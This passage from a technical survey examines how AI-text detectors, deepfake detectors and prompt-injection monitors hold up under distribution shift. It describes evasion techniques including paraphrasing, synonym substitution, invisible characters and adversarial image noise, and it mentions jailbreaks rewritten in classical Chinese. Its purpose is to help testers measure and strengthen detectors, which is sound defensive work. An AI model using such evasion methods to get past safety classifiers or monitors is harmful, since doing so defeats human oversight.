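The RAID team ran a contest to test how well one detector could handle all of these conditions if its developers knew them in advance (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). The organizers gave nine teams the benchmark's training data and attack code. The hidden test set had new documents but no new domains or generators.

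| Detector | AI text caught, unaltered | AI text caught, with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, not trained on RAID | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| Leidos, best entry for each test | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 97.7% |

The best entry in the contest missed 0.6% of unaltered AI texts, compared with 21% for Binoculars, so training on the known conditions eliminated almost all of these misses. However, the contest was an in-distribution test, and the organisers warn that its results do not imply that detectors will generalise to unseen models.

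Part of the success may also come from shortcuts in the data. In the examples the organisers checked by hand, all the generated recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. After they removed the worst of these differences, a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.7%. The drop was small, but they had removed only differences they noticed.

The contest also set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, so that every detector flagged 5% of the human-written text in every domain. The results therefore could not show whether a detector wrongly flags poems more often than recipes. Testing for that requires keeping a detector's threshold fixed across domains.

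### One threshold on new datasets

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tests detectors across domains and generators. The researchers trained the detectors on HC3 Plus, which contains human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, as well as translations, summaries and paraphrases. They chose each detector's threshold on held-out HC3 Plus data and never changed it.

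Two standard classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, had balanced accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5% on new HC3 Plus questions. The next table shows their errors on M4, a benchmark with five English domains.

| Domain in M4 | BERT, human text flagged | BERT, AI text missed | RoBERTa, human text flagged | RoBERTa, AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| wikiHow | 6.6% | 31.9% | 49.2% | 20.7% |
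| Reddit | 0.9% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 6.2% |
| arXiv abstracts | 41.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

RoBERTa and BERT had similar average balanced accuracies on M4 (79.6% and 77.9%), but their false positive rates differed by domain. RoBERTa flagged about half of the human texts from Wikipedia, wikiHow and Reddit but none of the human abstracts. BERT, by contrast, had its highest false positive rate on abstracts, so a journal editor and a forum moderator would need different detectors.

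The researchers then combined a newer classifier, DeBERTa, with 30 measured features of the text, such as readability and vocabulary. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 86.0% on M4, but its false positive rate rose from 0.6% on HC3 Plus questions to 18.6% on M4 and 44.5% on another large collection. A new threshold would fix only part of this, because AUROC also fell, from 1.000 to 0.944 and 0.815. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, the false positive rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points on M4, compared with 0.06 on HC3 Plus questions, so a developer with only in-distribution results could not have told the better runs from the worse ones.

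M4 also does not test every generator in every domain, so the effects of the two cannot always be separated. All of its Dolly 2 texts come from wikiHow, and all of its Llama texts are peer reviews. One feature-augmented detector caught only 12.8% of the Llama texts, but the plain BERT classifier missed half of all AI-written peer reviews, so the low detection rate could be due to Llama, peer reviews, or both.

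### Commercial detectors on newer generators

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since RAID. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free RoBERTa detector on texts such as news, novels, CVs and product reviews. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long texts and mostly below 1% on short ones. At worst, Pangram missed 2% of restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero and Originality.ai had false positive rates of at most 1% on longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones. The free detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts as AI-written, according to a 2025 summary of the same title from BFI, the economists' institute.

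Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it can tolerate before comparing detectors. With a limit of 0.5%, they found that only Pangram met it without losing accuracy.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the same three products on human text, AI text from a short prompt, and AI text that imitates a particular author. The human sample was 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). Each product missed at most 0.7% of the AI texts from a short prompt but caught far fewer of the imitations. A test with only one simple prompt per text would not have revealed this drop, even with the newest generators.

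A detector with no false positives on 495 independent passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and passages by the same author are not fully independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no false positives for Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Pangram's developers had used RAID's training set for their contest entry, so RAID's human texts were not a new source for Pangram.

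*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers gave large language models a text and a simple prompt asking who wrote it, then compared the answers with Pangram's. On 24 benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. This is strong evidence that prompting, which did badly in earlier years, now works on English text of this kind. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so the study is not an independent test of that product.

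*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the AI-labelled articles human and 10 of the human-labelled articles AI-written or mixed. These 118 disagreements show that at least one detector makes many more errors on these articles than on benchmarks, but we can't tell which one because nobody knows who wrote the articles.

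### Non-native writers, other languages and short texts

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) reports the best-known failure on human writing. The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays, but their average false positive rate on the TOEFL essays was 61.2% (also reported in Liang's 2025 thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

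The two sets also differ in source, topic and the writers' ages, so this comparison alone can't show that language background caused the errors. Liang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, even though an AI had now edited them, and flagged more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged also had lower perplexity than the rest. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, and many of these detectors evidently treated predictable text as machine-written.

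A newer detector did better on a larger sample. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was widely available. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken TOEFL or a similar test.

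The 2023 finding was about other detectors, so this result does not refute it. The applicants probably also wrote better English than many TOEFL candidates, and Isley and colleagues counted only verdicts that GPTZero gave with high confidence. Their result does show that the bias is avoidable in AI-text detection. A buyer should ask for a test of the current version on writers like the institution's own.

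Detectors can still falsely flag human text in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available English-trained detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages and had an AUROC of 0.29, far below chance. A classifier fine-tuned on Kazakh ranked texts well but flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. Statistical detectors with thresholds set on human Kazakh text kept their false positive rates near 1% but missed much of the machine-written text.

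Short texts make detectors less reliable even in English. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human documents and then cut the texts to 50 words. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the shortened human texts. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, kept its false positive rate at 1%, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%.

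### Differences between academic subjects

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in four subjects. Neither product flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. Of the abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors behave unevenly across subjects, but Pangram's results on older abstracts suggest another explanation. Pangram flagged none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–2015, which puts its underlying false positive rate on such abstracts below about 2%. If it tended to misclassify theological prose as AI-written, it should have flagged some of the older theology. The recent theologians may have used AI more, or their own style may have moved towards that of chatbots. Karr and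 colleagues accept that the recent flags are not confirmed false positives.

### Human text that AI has edited

Many people now write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. Karr and colleagues imitated this by having Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve its prose.

| Abstracts after Gemini's rewrite | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
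| From 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older abstracts after they were edited. If an institution counts edited abstracts as human, that is a false positive rate of 64.4%. If it counts them as AI-written, Pangram missed 35.6%. On the older abstracts, Pangram separated rewritten texts from originals with an AUROC of 0.98, so it evidently detects the model's wording very well, but this doesn't show who had the ideas. Karr and colleagues call these light edits, though Gemini was free to change more than the grammar, so the figures may overstate the risk to someone who uses AI only to correct mistakes.

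Benchmarks also disagree about when edited text counts as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a language model has edited, although one of their sources includes edits that change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on these texts, which is more informative than counting a difference in definitions as thousands of errors.

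A detector's results can also depend on which model edited the text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai flagged 88% of human articles that Mistral or Gemma 3 had slightly polished, but light polishing by Claude Sonnet 4 made little difference to its results.

A tester can avoid choosing a single cut-off by reporting results for several amounts of editing. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) turns human documents into AI text in six steps. Claude Haiku, used as a detector, was 91.2% accurate on the original essays, 62.9% at the fourth step and 75.2% at the last. A test with only fully human and fully AI essays would have left out the hardest cases, which are probably also the most common in a classroom.

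### What rewriting does to detection

A machine-written text is still labeled machine-written after another program rewrites it, because no human has written any of it. Testers must check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning and is good enough to use, since a garbled essay wouldn't help someone cheat even if it passed a detector. For rewritten jailbreaks, they instead check whether the request is still harmful.

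Shill and Nandi used RAID texts to measure the effect on nine detectors. They kept each detector's threshold at the level that flags 1% of unaltered human documents.

| Detector | Change to the AI text | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Paraphrase | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| RoBERTa | Paraphrase | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |
| Binoculars | Synonyms | 0.854 | 0.673 | 74% | 30% |
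| RADAR | Synonyms | 0.874 | 0.866 | 24% | 16% |

Paraphrase raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered the detection rate for all nine. Both can happen because the paraphrasing model makes the AI texts' scores more alike. The lowest-scoring texts move up, which raises AUROC, while some of the highest-scoring ones fall below the threshold. Synonyms caused a less obvious mismatch between the two measures for RADAR. Shill and Nandi say that synonyms barely affect trained classifiers, which is true of AUROC, but RADAR lost a third of its detections.

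Most earlier studies altered only the AI texts and compared them with clean human ones, but Shill and Nandi altered both. When they added invisible characters to only the AI texts, the AUROC of a simple perplexity-type detector rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When they altered both, it fell to 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents because it was detecting the alteration. Cleaning the text before scoring brought the false positive rate back to 1%, but such cleaning can't undo synonym substitution or paraphrasing.

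This two-sided comparison is fair for invisible characters because they don't change the human author's words. It is less clearly fair for paraphrasing, because a human text that a language model has paraphrased is no longer plainly human. Some of the resulting "false positives" may therefore be correct.

Training a detector on a known paraphraser helps a great deal. In the RAID contest, Pangram still caught 91.6% of paraphrased texts, but its developers had the paraphraser's code. Karr and colleagues instead rewrote AI-written abstracts with a commercial product, after which neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged more than 4% of them. The two tests used different thresholds and versions of Pangram, so the difference is not due only to the unfamiliar rewriter. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some that evaded detection may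 have been useless. Even so, a high score on a benchmark's own paraphrases is evidently poor evidence of how well a detector handles other rewriting tools.

### How new generators date a benchmark

RAID's newest generators are GPT-4 and models from the same period, which few people still use. A detector can do well on text from these models and still miss text from newer ones. The DeBERTa detector with 30 text features caught 99.6% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote to questions from HC3 Plus, but only 82.7% of 1,000 answers by Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers describe the second test as a harder setting, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the drop.

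Public benchmarks also become less useful over time because developers train on them. When Dugan and colleagues released RAID, they predicted that developers would specialise in the conditions it covers, even without training on its examples, and that inflated claims would return.

Testing on generators released after the detector was trained solves both problems on the AI side. The detector cannot have trained on their text unless its developers have updated it since. Commercial detectors change often (the studies in this section used four versions of Pangram), so testers need to record the version and the date. Running an older generator on the same prompts then shows how much of any drop in performance is due to the new generator.

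Human-written test samples are harder to choose, because text from before ChatGPT is certain to be human but also old. A detector could seem to recognise human writing when it only recognises dated subjects. Desai and colleagues checked for this after noticing that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in the text as a reason for a "human" verdict. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For each type of judgement, the change altered at most four verdicts by each of the three leading models, no more than running the same prompt twice did. An open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 of its verdicts on who had the ideas.

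Recent human text avoids this problem, but its labels are uncertain. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in their study was released. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the older human texts. The increase could come from false positives on new writing or from AI articles that Pangram missed. Telling these apart would require human text of known origin, such as essays written under supervision.

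## Deepfake detectors on material collected from the internet

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording created or altered with AI to look or sound genuine. Researchers can test a detector on deepfakes they generate themselves or on ones that people have shared online. Collected material may differ from the detector's training data in generator, language, editing method and file quality all at once, and someone has to work out afterwards which items are fake.

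### Collecting and labelling suspected fakes

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that people suspected of being fake. They took files and links submitted to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked media for journalists and fact-checkers, and later for the public. They added posts from X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated in Community Notes, the site's crowd-sourced fact-checks. After removing duplicates, and images and videos without a realistic face, they had 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages, but 79% of it was in English.

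Seven people labelled the items. They searched for the original source and for published fact-checks, and looked for signs of AI such as lips that don't quite match the words. They left out any item they could not label.

Audio was the hardest to label because a skilled impressionist can sound like a cloned voice. When sources did not establish whether a recording was real, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if something else about it was suspicious and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this makes the audio labels depend on existing detectors. The audio results therefore partly measure how well detectors agree with each other.

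### How far scores fell and how much came back

The table shows the AUROC of nine published detectors on their developers' original test data, on the new collection, and on the new collection after retraining. For the last column, the team retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Original test data | New collection | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
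| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (image) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (image) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (image) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 or 0.73 |

The abstract reports that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the video scores in the table give a fall of 41%. These percentages also understate the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The detectors' average advantage over guessing shrank by 89% for video, 97% for audio and 92% for images.

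UFD's F1 score rose from 0.75 on its original test data to 0.77 on the new collection, even though UFD flagged 99% of the genuine images as fake. Most images in the collection are fake, so a detector can get a good F1 score by flagging everything.

Retraining helped audio detectors most, and two of the three video detectors improved substantially. The study gives two conflicting results for NPR, an image detector. Its text fits the lower one, which would mean that retraining barely helped with images. Chandra and colleagues suggest that there were too few images to retrain on. The training and test data come from the same collection and year, so the scores after retraining don't show how well the detectors would work on the next year's fakes.

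The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven providers on a sample, then ran the best three for each medium on the whole collection. The best accuracy was 78% for video and 89% for audio. For images, one of the study's tables gives 82% and another gives 86%. The third-ranked video model, however, was right only 59% of the time. One of the leading image models almost never flagged a genuine picture but missed 29% of the fakes.

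Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, but they didn't test any. They based the estimate on a second check of about 10% of the labels, in which the team lead disagreed with 7% to 9% of those checked. This check measured agreement, and two people can agree on a wrong label. The labellers could also search the web and discard difficult items, whereas the detectors had only the file. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the labels are consistent than that people outperform detectors at the same task.

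### Which causes the study could separate

The team looked for causes by comparing accuracy on items with and without certain traits. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on videos with each trait.

| Trait of the video | Published detectors | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently made by a diffusion model, such as OpenAI's Sora | 21% lower | 5% lower |
| Only some of the faces altered | 31% lower | 17% lower |
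| Objects, places or bodies altered | 17% lower | 35% lower |

The evidence is strongest for new methods of generating fakes. The detectors did worse on diffusion videos, but most of that gap disappeared once they were trained on some. Partial edits remained difficult after retraining, probably because most video detectors are designed for videos that are fake throughout and altered in the face. The gap for alterations outside the face grew, perhaps because retraining mainly improved detection of altered faces.

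The effect of language is harder to judge. Retrained audio detectors were 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English, but their training data included some of this collection's non-English speech, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a language that is absent from training. Recordings in other languages may also differ in sound quality or in the voice-cloning tool used. Background music, which anyone making a fake can add, had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 18% and raising the miss rate by 26%.

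These comparisons are all between different items, so none isolates a cause as a paired test would. Many errors also involved none of the traits. For example, only a third of the audio errors had background music.

The study did not measure how compression and resizing by social media platforms affect detection. An effect is likely because many detectors rely on fine pixel patterns that shrinking an image can blur. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality caused most open-source detectors to fail.

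Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found indirect evidence while building *RAID*, an image dataset unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name. They started from a collection in which each AI image had been processed to have the same file format and compression strength as a matching real photograph. The published version of a well-known 2020 detector had an AUROC of 0.46 on these images, and retraining it on similar images raised this to 0.99. They suspect that the processing contributed to the low initial score, but the images also came from newer generators than those in the detector's original training data.

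Images collected from several platforms differ in content as well as processing, because different people post different pictures on each site. WildRF, as *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes it, keeps the compression and resizing that each platform applied, and detectors are usually trained on its Reddit images and tested on those from X and Facebook. To isolate the effect of processing, a tester can upload the same genuine and fake files to a platform, download them again and compare the detector's scores on the two versions.

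### Who had to notice the fake

How a test's material is collected determines which fakes it contains. WildRF searched for hashtags such as #midjourney, which people use when they are open about using AI. Someone who wants to deceive will avoid such tags. Deepfake-Eval-2024 includes unlabelled fakes, but only those that somebody doubted enough to submit or flag.

This can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 fakes are circulating and a detector's success depends on how convincing they are.

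| Kind of fake | In circulation | In the collection | Share the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 600 | 60 | 95% |
| Doubtful | 300 | 150 | 60% |
| Convincing enough that nobody asks | 100 | 0 | 20% |

In this invented example, the detector catches 77% of the fakes in circulation but 70% of those in the collection, because few people submit obvious fakes. If there were 400 of the most convincing fakes instead of 100, the detector would catch only 64% of those in circulation, and the collection would overstate its detection rate. Correcting for these differences requires knowing how many fakes went unnoticed.

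The genuine items are a selected group too, because somebody also suspected them. They are hard negatives, so they are useful for estimating how often a detector would mislead a fact-checker. A platform that scans every upload would mostly process ordinary pictures and needs a separate estimate for those. Leaving out items that the labellers could not settle makes the test easier, because it removes some of the hardest genuine and fake items.

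Collections also become outdated. The commercial models in the study were the versions available in December 2024, and the fakes came from that year's generators. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to the data until May 2027, when they expect generators to be far more advanced than the ones that made these fakes.

### A newer collection and an official scheme

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses some of these problems. Language models regularly search news outlets, fact-checking sites and related posts for new cases, and human reviewers admit an image only if a source documents that AI created or altered it. The selection uses no AI-image detector, which avoids the circularity in the earlier study's audio labels. The first version has 600 AI images and 638 photographs.

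All ten image detectors tested did worse on images that had circulated in connection with news and public claims than on eight other benchmarks. The detector that did best on those benchmarks fell from an average balanced accuracy of 95% to 61%. Another detector, OmniAID, fell from 99% on WildRF, whose images were collected from social media by hashtag, to 63%.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 79%, catching 60% of the AI images and flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Those figures are for pictures cropped out of any surrounding post, and most of the general-purpose models did better with the whole post. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the original post or collage and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the average detection rate by 13 points for eight general-purpose models but raised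 it by 5 points for the image detectors. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the claim, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by 45 points. An operator should therefore test these models on the version they will receive in use, whether that is a screenshot or the bare picture.

The collection also contains 20 edited photographs paired with their originals. Each pair shows the same scene, so the subject of the photograph can't explain a missed edit. This makes the pairs a cleaner test of partial edits than Deepfake-Eval-2024, although there are few of them. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors and models tested classified both pictures in that pair correctly. Gemini classified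 both correctly in eight of the 20 pairs, and in 17 pairs most of the 24 passed both pictures as real.

Selection bias remains, because only documented fakes can be included. Yu and colleagues say their sample emphasises traceable cases. One fact-checking site supplied 131 of the AI images, and two news sites supplied 59% of the photographs. False positive rates measured on professional news pictures may understate the rates on blurry phone pictures that people have forwarded several times. The training data of some general-purpose models may also have included the fakes or the articles debunking them. Adding new cases regularly should make the dataset's age less of a problem, provided that testers report results for those cases separately.

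The UK Government (2026), in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, announced an official scheme to test detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. A four-day event in January, with more than 350 participants, included partly manipulated media as well as wholly real and wholly fake items. According to *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026), a government case study, the results will set standards for industry once the work is complete. Neither document gives error rates or explains how the test cases were chosen, so readers can't yet judge whether the scheme avoids the biases of public collections.

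### Images built to defeat detectors

The image dataset RAID tests how detectors cope with someone who deliberately alters pictures to fool them. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 AI images from four generators, and added a faint pattern of noise to each. For an image x with the correct label y, they looked for the noise δ that makes seven detectors as wrong as possible on average:

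maximise (1/7) Σ_m L(f_m(x + δ), y), with no value in δ larger than ε

Here f_m is the score from detector m, and L is a loss that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The limit ε was 8, 16 or 32 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale for each colour. Applying each of the three limits to 24,000 images gives 72,000 altered images. The current release adds two sets of the same size, made with other attack algorithms.

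Designing the noise against several detectors matters because noise designed for one often fails against a detector with a different architecture. Noise designed against six of the seven detectors at the middle limit reduced the AUROC of the seventh to between 0.02 and 0.36. In a separate comparison, random noise with the same limits reduced AUROC by at most 16%, while the designed noise reduced it by 65% to 87%.

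Four detectors that were not used to design the noise appear in both this study and the one by Yu and colleagues. The table gives their AUROC, with the adversarial images at the middle limit.

| Detector | Eight other benchmarks | Circulating images | RAID, unaltered | RAID, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
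| Effort | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Of the four detectors, OmniAID did best on circulating images and worst on adversarial ones. Four detectors are too few to show a general pattern, and the two teams may have used different versions, but a buyer could choose a different product depending on which test they relied on.

RAID can't show how often such attacks happen or how well they would work on social media. The noise was not designed to survive compression, and the images are small crops stored without loss of quality, so a platform's processing might weaken the noise. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real photographs to look fake, which explains how AUROC can fall far below 0.5. Someone spreading a fake only needs to alter the fake, so these scores don't directly give a miss rate. The researchers treat a poor result as strong evidence that a detector is fragile, but do not treat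 a good result as proof that it is robust.

People who made the fakes collected from the internet wanted to convince other people and may never have tried to evade a detector. A good result on these fakes is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch fakes designed to evade it.

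## How to choose which shifts to test

A detector may receive far more kinds of unfamiliar data than anyone has time to test. Testers who choose shifts by convenience, for example by downloading a popular public dataset, may miss the ones their own users and attackers will introduce. It is safer to start with a written description of where the detector will run and check that description against real traffic. Testers can then decide which data to hold out and which conditions to construct.

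### Describing the deployment

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support assistant that reads customers' messages and attachments, and a monitor flags prompt injections hidden in them. The team trained the monitor on web chats from last spring and on public collections of attacks.

| Property | Training data | In use now | Expected within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Shoppers | Shoppers and sellers | The same |
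| Products | Web chat | Web chat, phone app, sellers' portal | Email assistant |
| Languages | English | English 90%, German 7%, Spanish 3% | Polish |
| Length | Under 300 words | One message in 100 over 20,000 words | Longer case files |
| Tools | None | Order look-up | Refunds, web search |
| Model version | Current | Current | Its successor |
| Attackers | Public collections | Fraudsters copying prompts from forums | People who probe the monitor |

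Any difference between the training data and present or expected use is a candidate shift. The team can get most of the figures on present use from logs, but it has to ask people who know the company's plans about expected changes.

Logs are also a poor guide to attackers, because attacks that nobody noticed aren't labeled in them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor looks for new attacks on its safety classifier, using customer feedback, internal exercises in which staff play the attacker, recent preprints and security forums. The company separates attacks that are new in form, such as a familiar harmful request rewritten in classical Chinese, from harms that are new in content, such as requests for help with gambling in ordinary language.

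This distinction also determines which harmless examples a test needs. If the attacks come in a new form, such as classical Chinese, the test also needs ordinary requests in that form, so that a detector can't pass by flagging everything written that way. For harms with new content, the harmless examples should be innocent questions on the same subject, such as how to stop gambling.

### Comparing the test set with real traffic

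A written description leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. To find those gaps, the team can train a classifier to tell its test set from real traffic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two sets and label each example with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
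3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict which set an example came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

The result can also be an AUROC, as in *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026), which compares real and synthetic computer logs. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found little difference between the two sets, and a value near 1.0 means it can almost always tell them apart.

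A small sample can make two different sets look alike. If the classifier is right with probability ½ + ε, and the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation for the chance of detecting a real difference is

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where n is the number of held-out examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 55% of the time has a 41% chance of revealing the difference with 200 held-out examples, and a 94% chance with 1,000.

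The score shows only that the sets differ. To learn how they differ, someone has to read the examples that the classifier labelled most confidently and look at the features it relied on. At the shop, those examples might be forwarded email threads, which nobody had thought to include in the test set.

The two sets need a similar mix of classes. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so if half of the test set consists of attacks, the classifier can do well just by recognising attacks. The shop should therefore compare only the harmless half of its test set with traffic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead adjusts the mix of real sessions. Its tests of software agents may contain misbehaviour, so 10 of the 30 real sessions it compares them with do too.

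One way to compare the realism of two transcripts is to ask a language model which is more realistic, which is practical when there are too few long transcripts to train a classifier. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses such a judge to examine one source of unrealism. It re-creates 50 tasks from real Claude Code sessions and has the judge compare each re-creation with the original, once in each order. Both transcripts start from the same task, so the judge can't identify the re-creation by an odd choice of task and has to rely on details such as the files and tool outputs.

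### What the AUROC can hide

A high AUROC may reflect how the data was stored. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) warns that a classifier can separate real search-engine sessions from simulated ones by a missing field or a different timestamp format. He therefore runs four controls: one classifier sees only which fields are present, another sees only statistics on the sequence of actions, a third gets no information about session length, and a fourth trains on shuffled labels. He discards the main result unless the missing-field and shuffled-label controls both stay below an AUROC of 0.55.

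Even a sound AUROC is a poor guide to whether a test will lead to the right decision. Across 48 runs of simulated users, Zerhoudi found almost no correlation (0.09) between how easily a classifier could tell them from real users and how well they ranked competing search systems. On one dataset, a simulator styled after a language model was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.80, yet its ranking agreed almost perfectly with the reference (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A simpler simulator was harder to detect, at 0.75, but its ranking agreed no better than chance. It chose links only by their position on the page and ignored relevance, which is what matters when comparing search systems. The study had only four simulators, so the correlation is weak evidence, but these two results show that a lower AUROC doesn't guarantee a better test.

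An AUROC near 0.5 can also hide a serious gap. Suppose that 10% of the shop's traffic consists of long case files, that the test set has none, and that the two sets are otherwise identical. The best possible classifier then has

AUROC = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × ½ = 0.55

The classifier detects the case files and performs at chance on everything else. If one message in 10,000 were of the missing kind, the AUROC would be 0.50005, which no sample of practical size could distinguish from chance.

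For rare gaps, a score for each message works better than a score for the whole set. Ming and colleagues turn each conversation into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, then measure its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))), summed over the ten nearest training examples x′

Ming and colleagues keep conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data, group the similar ones, and send a group to human reviewers once it reaches 30 conversations. The reviewers decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. A tester can use the same method with the test set in place of the training data. It will still miss an attack that has appeared fewer than 30 times. Ming and colleagues also consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable,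 so they leave that search to people.

The shop's team should therefore use these comparisons to find missing kinds of message, which it can then label and add. Lowering the AUROC to 0.5 is not a useful goal in itself.

### Holding out sources, products and later periods

Once the team decides what its test set should contain, it has to keep some of that material out of training. Leaving out whole datasets, as in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, tests a change of source. To test a change of product, the shop could train on web chat, set the threshold on messages from the phone app and test on the sellers' portal, much as Kramár and colleagues did with Google's products.

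Each group of closely related examples has to go entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If one customer's messages, or twenty variants of one attack, appear in both, the detector may be able to do well on the test just by recognising them.

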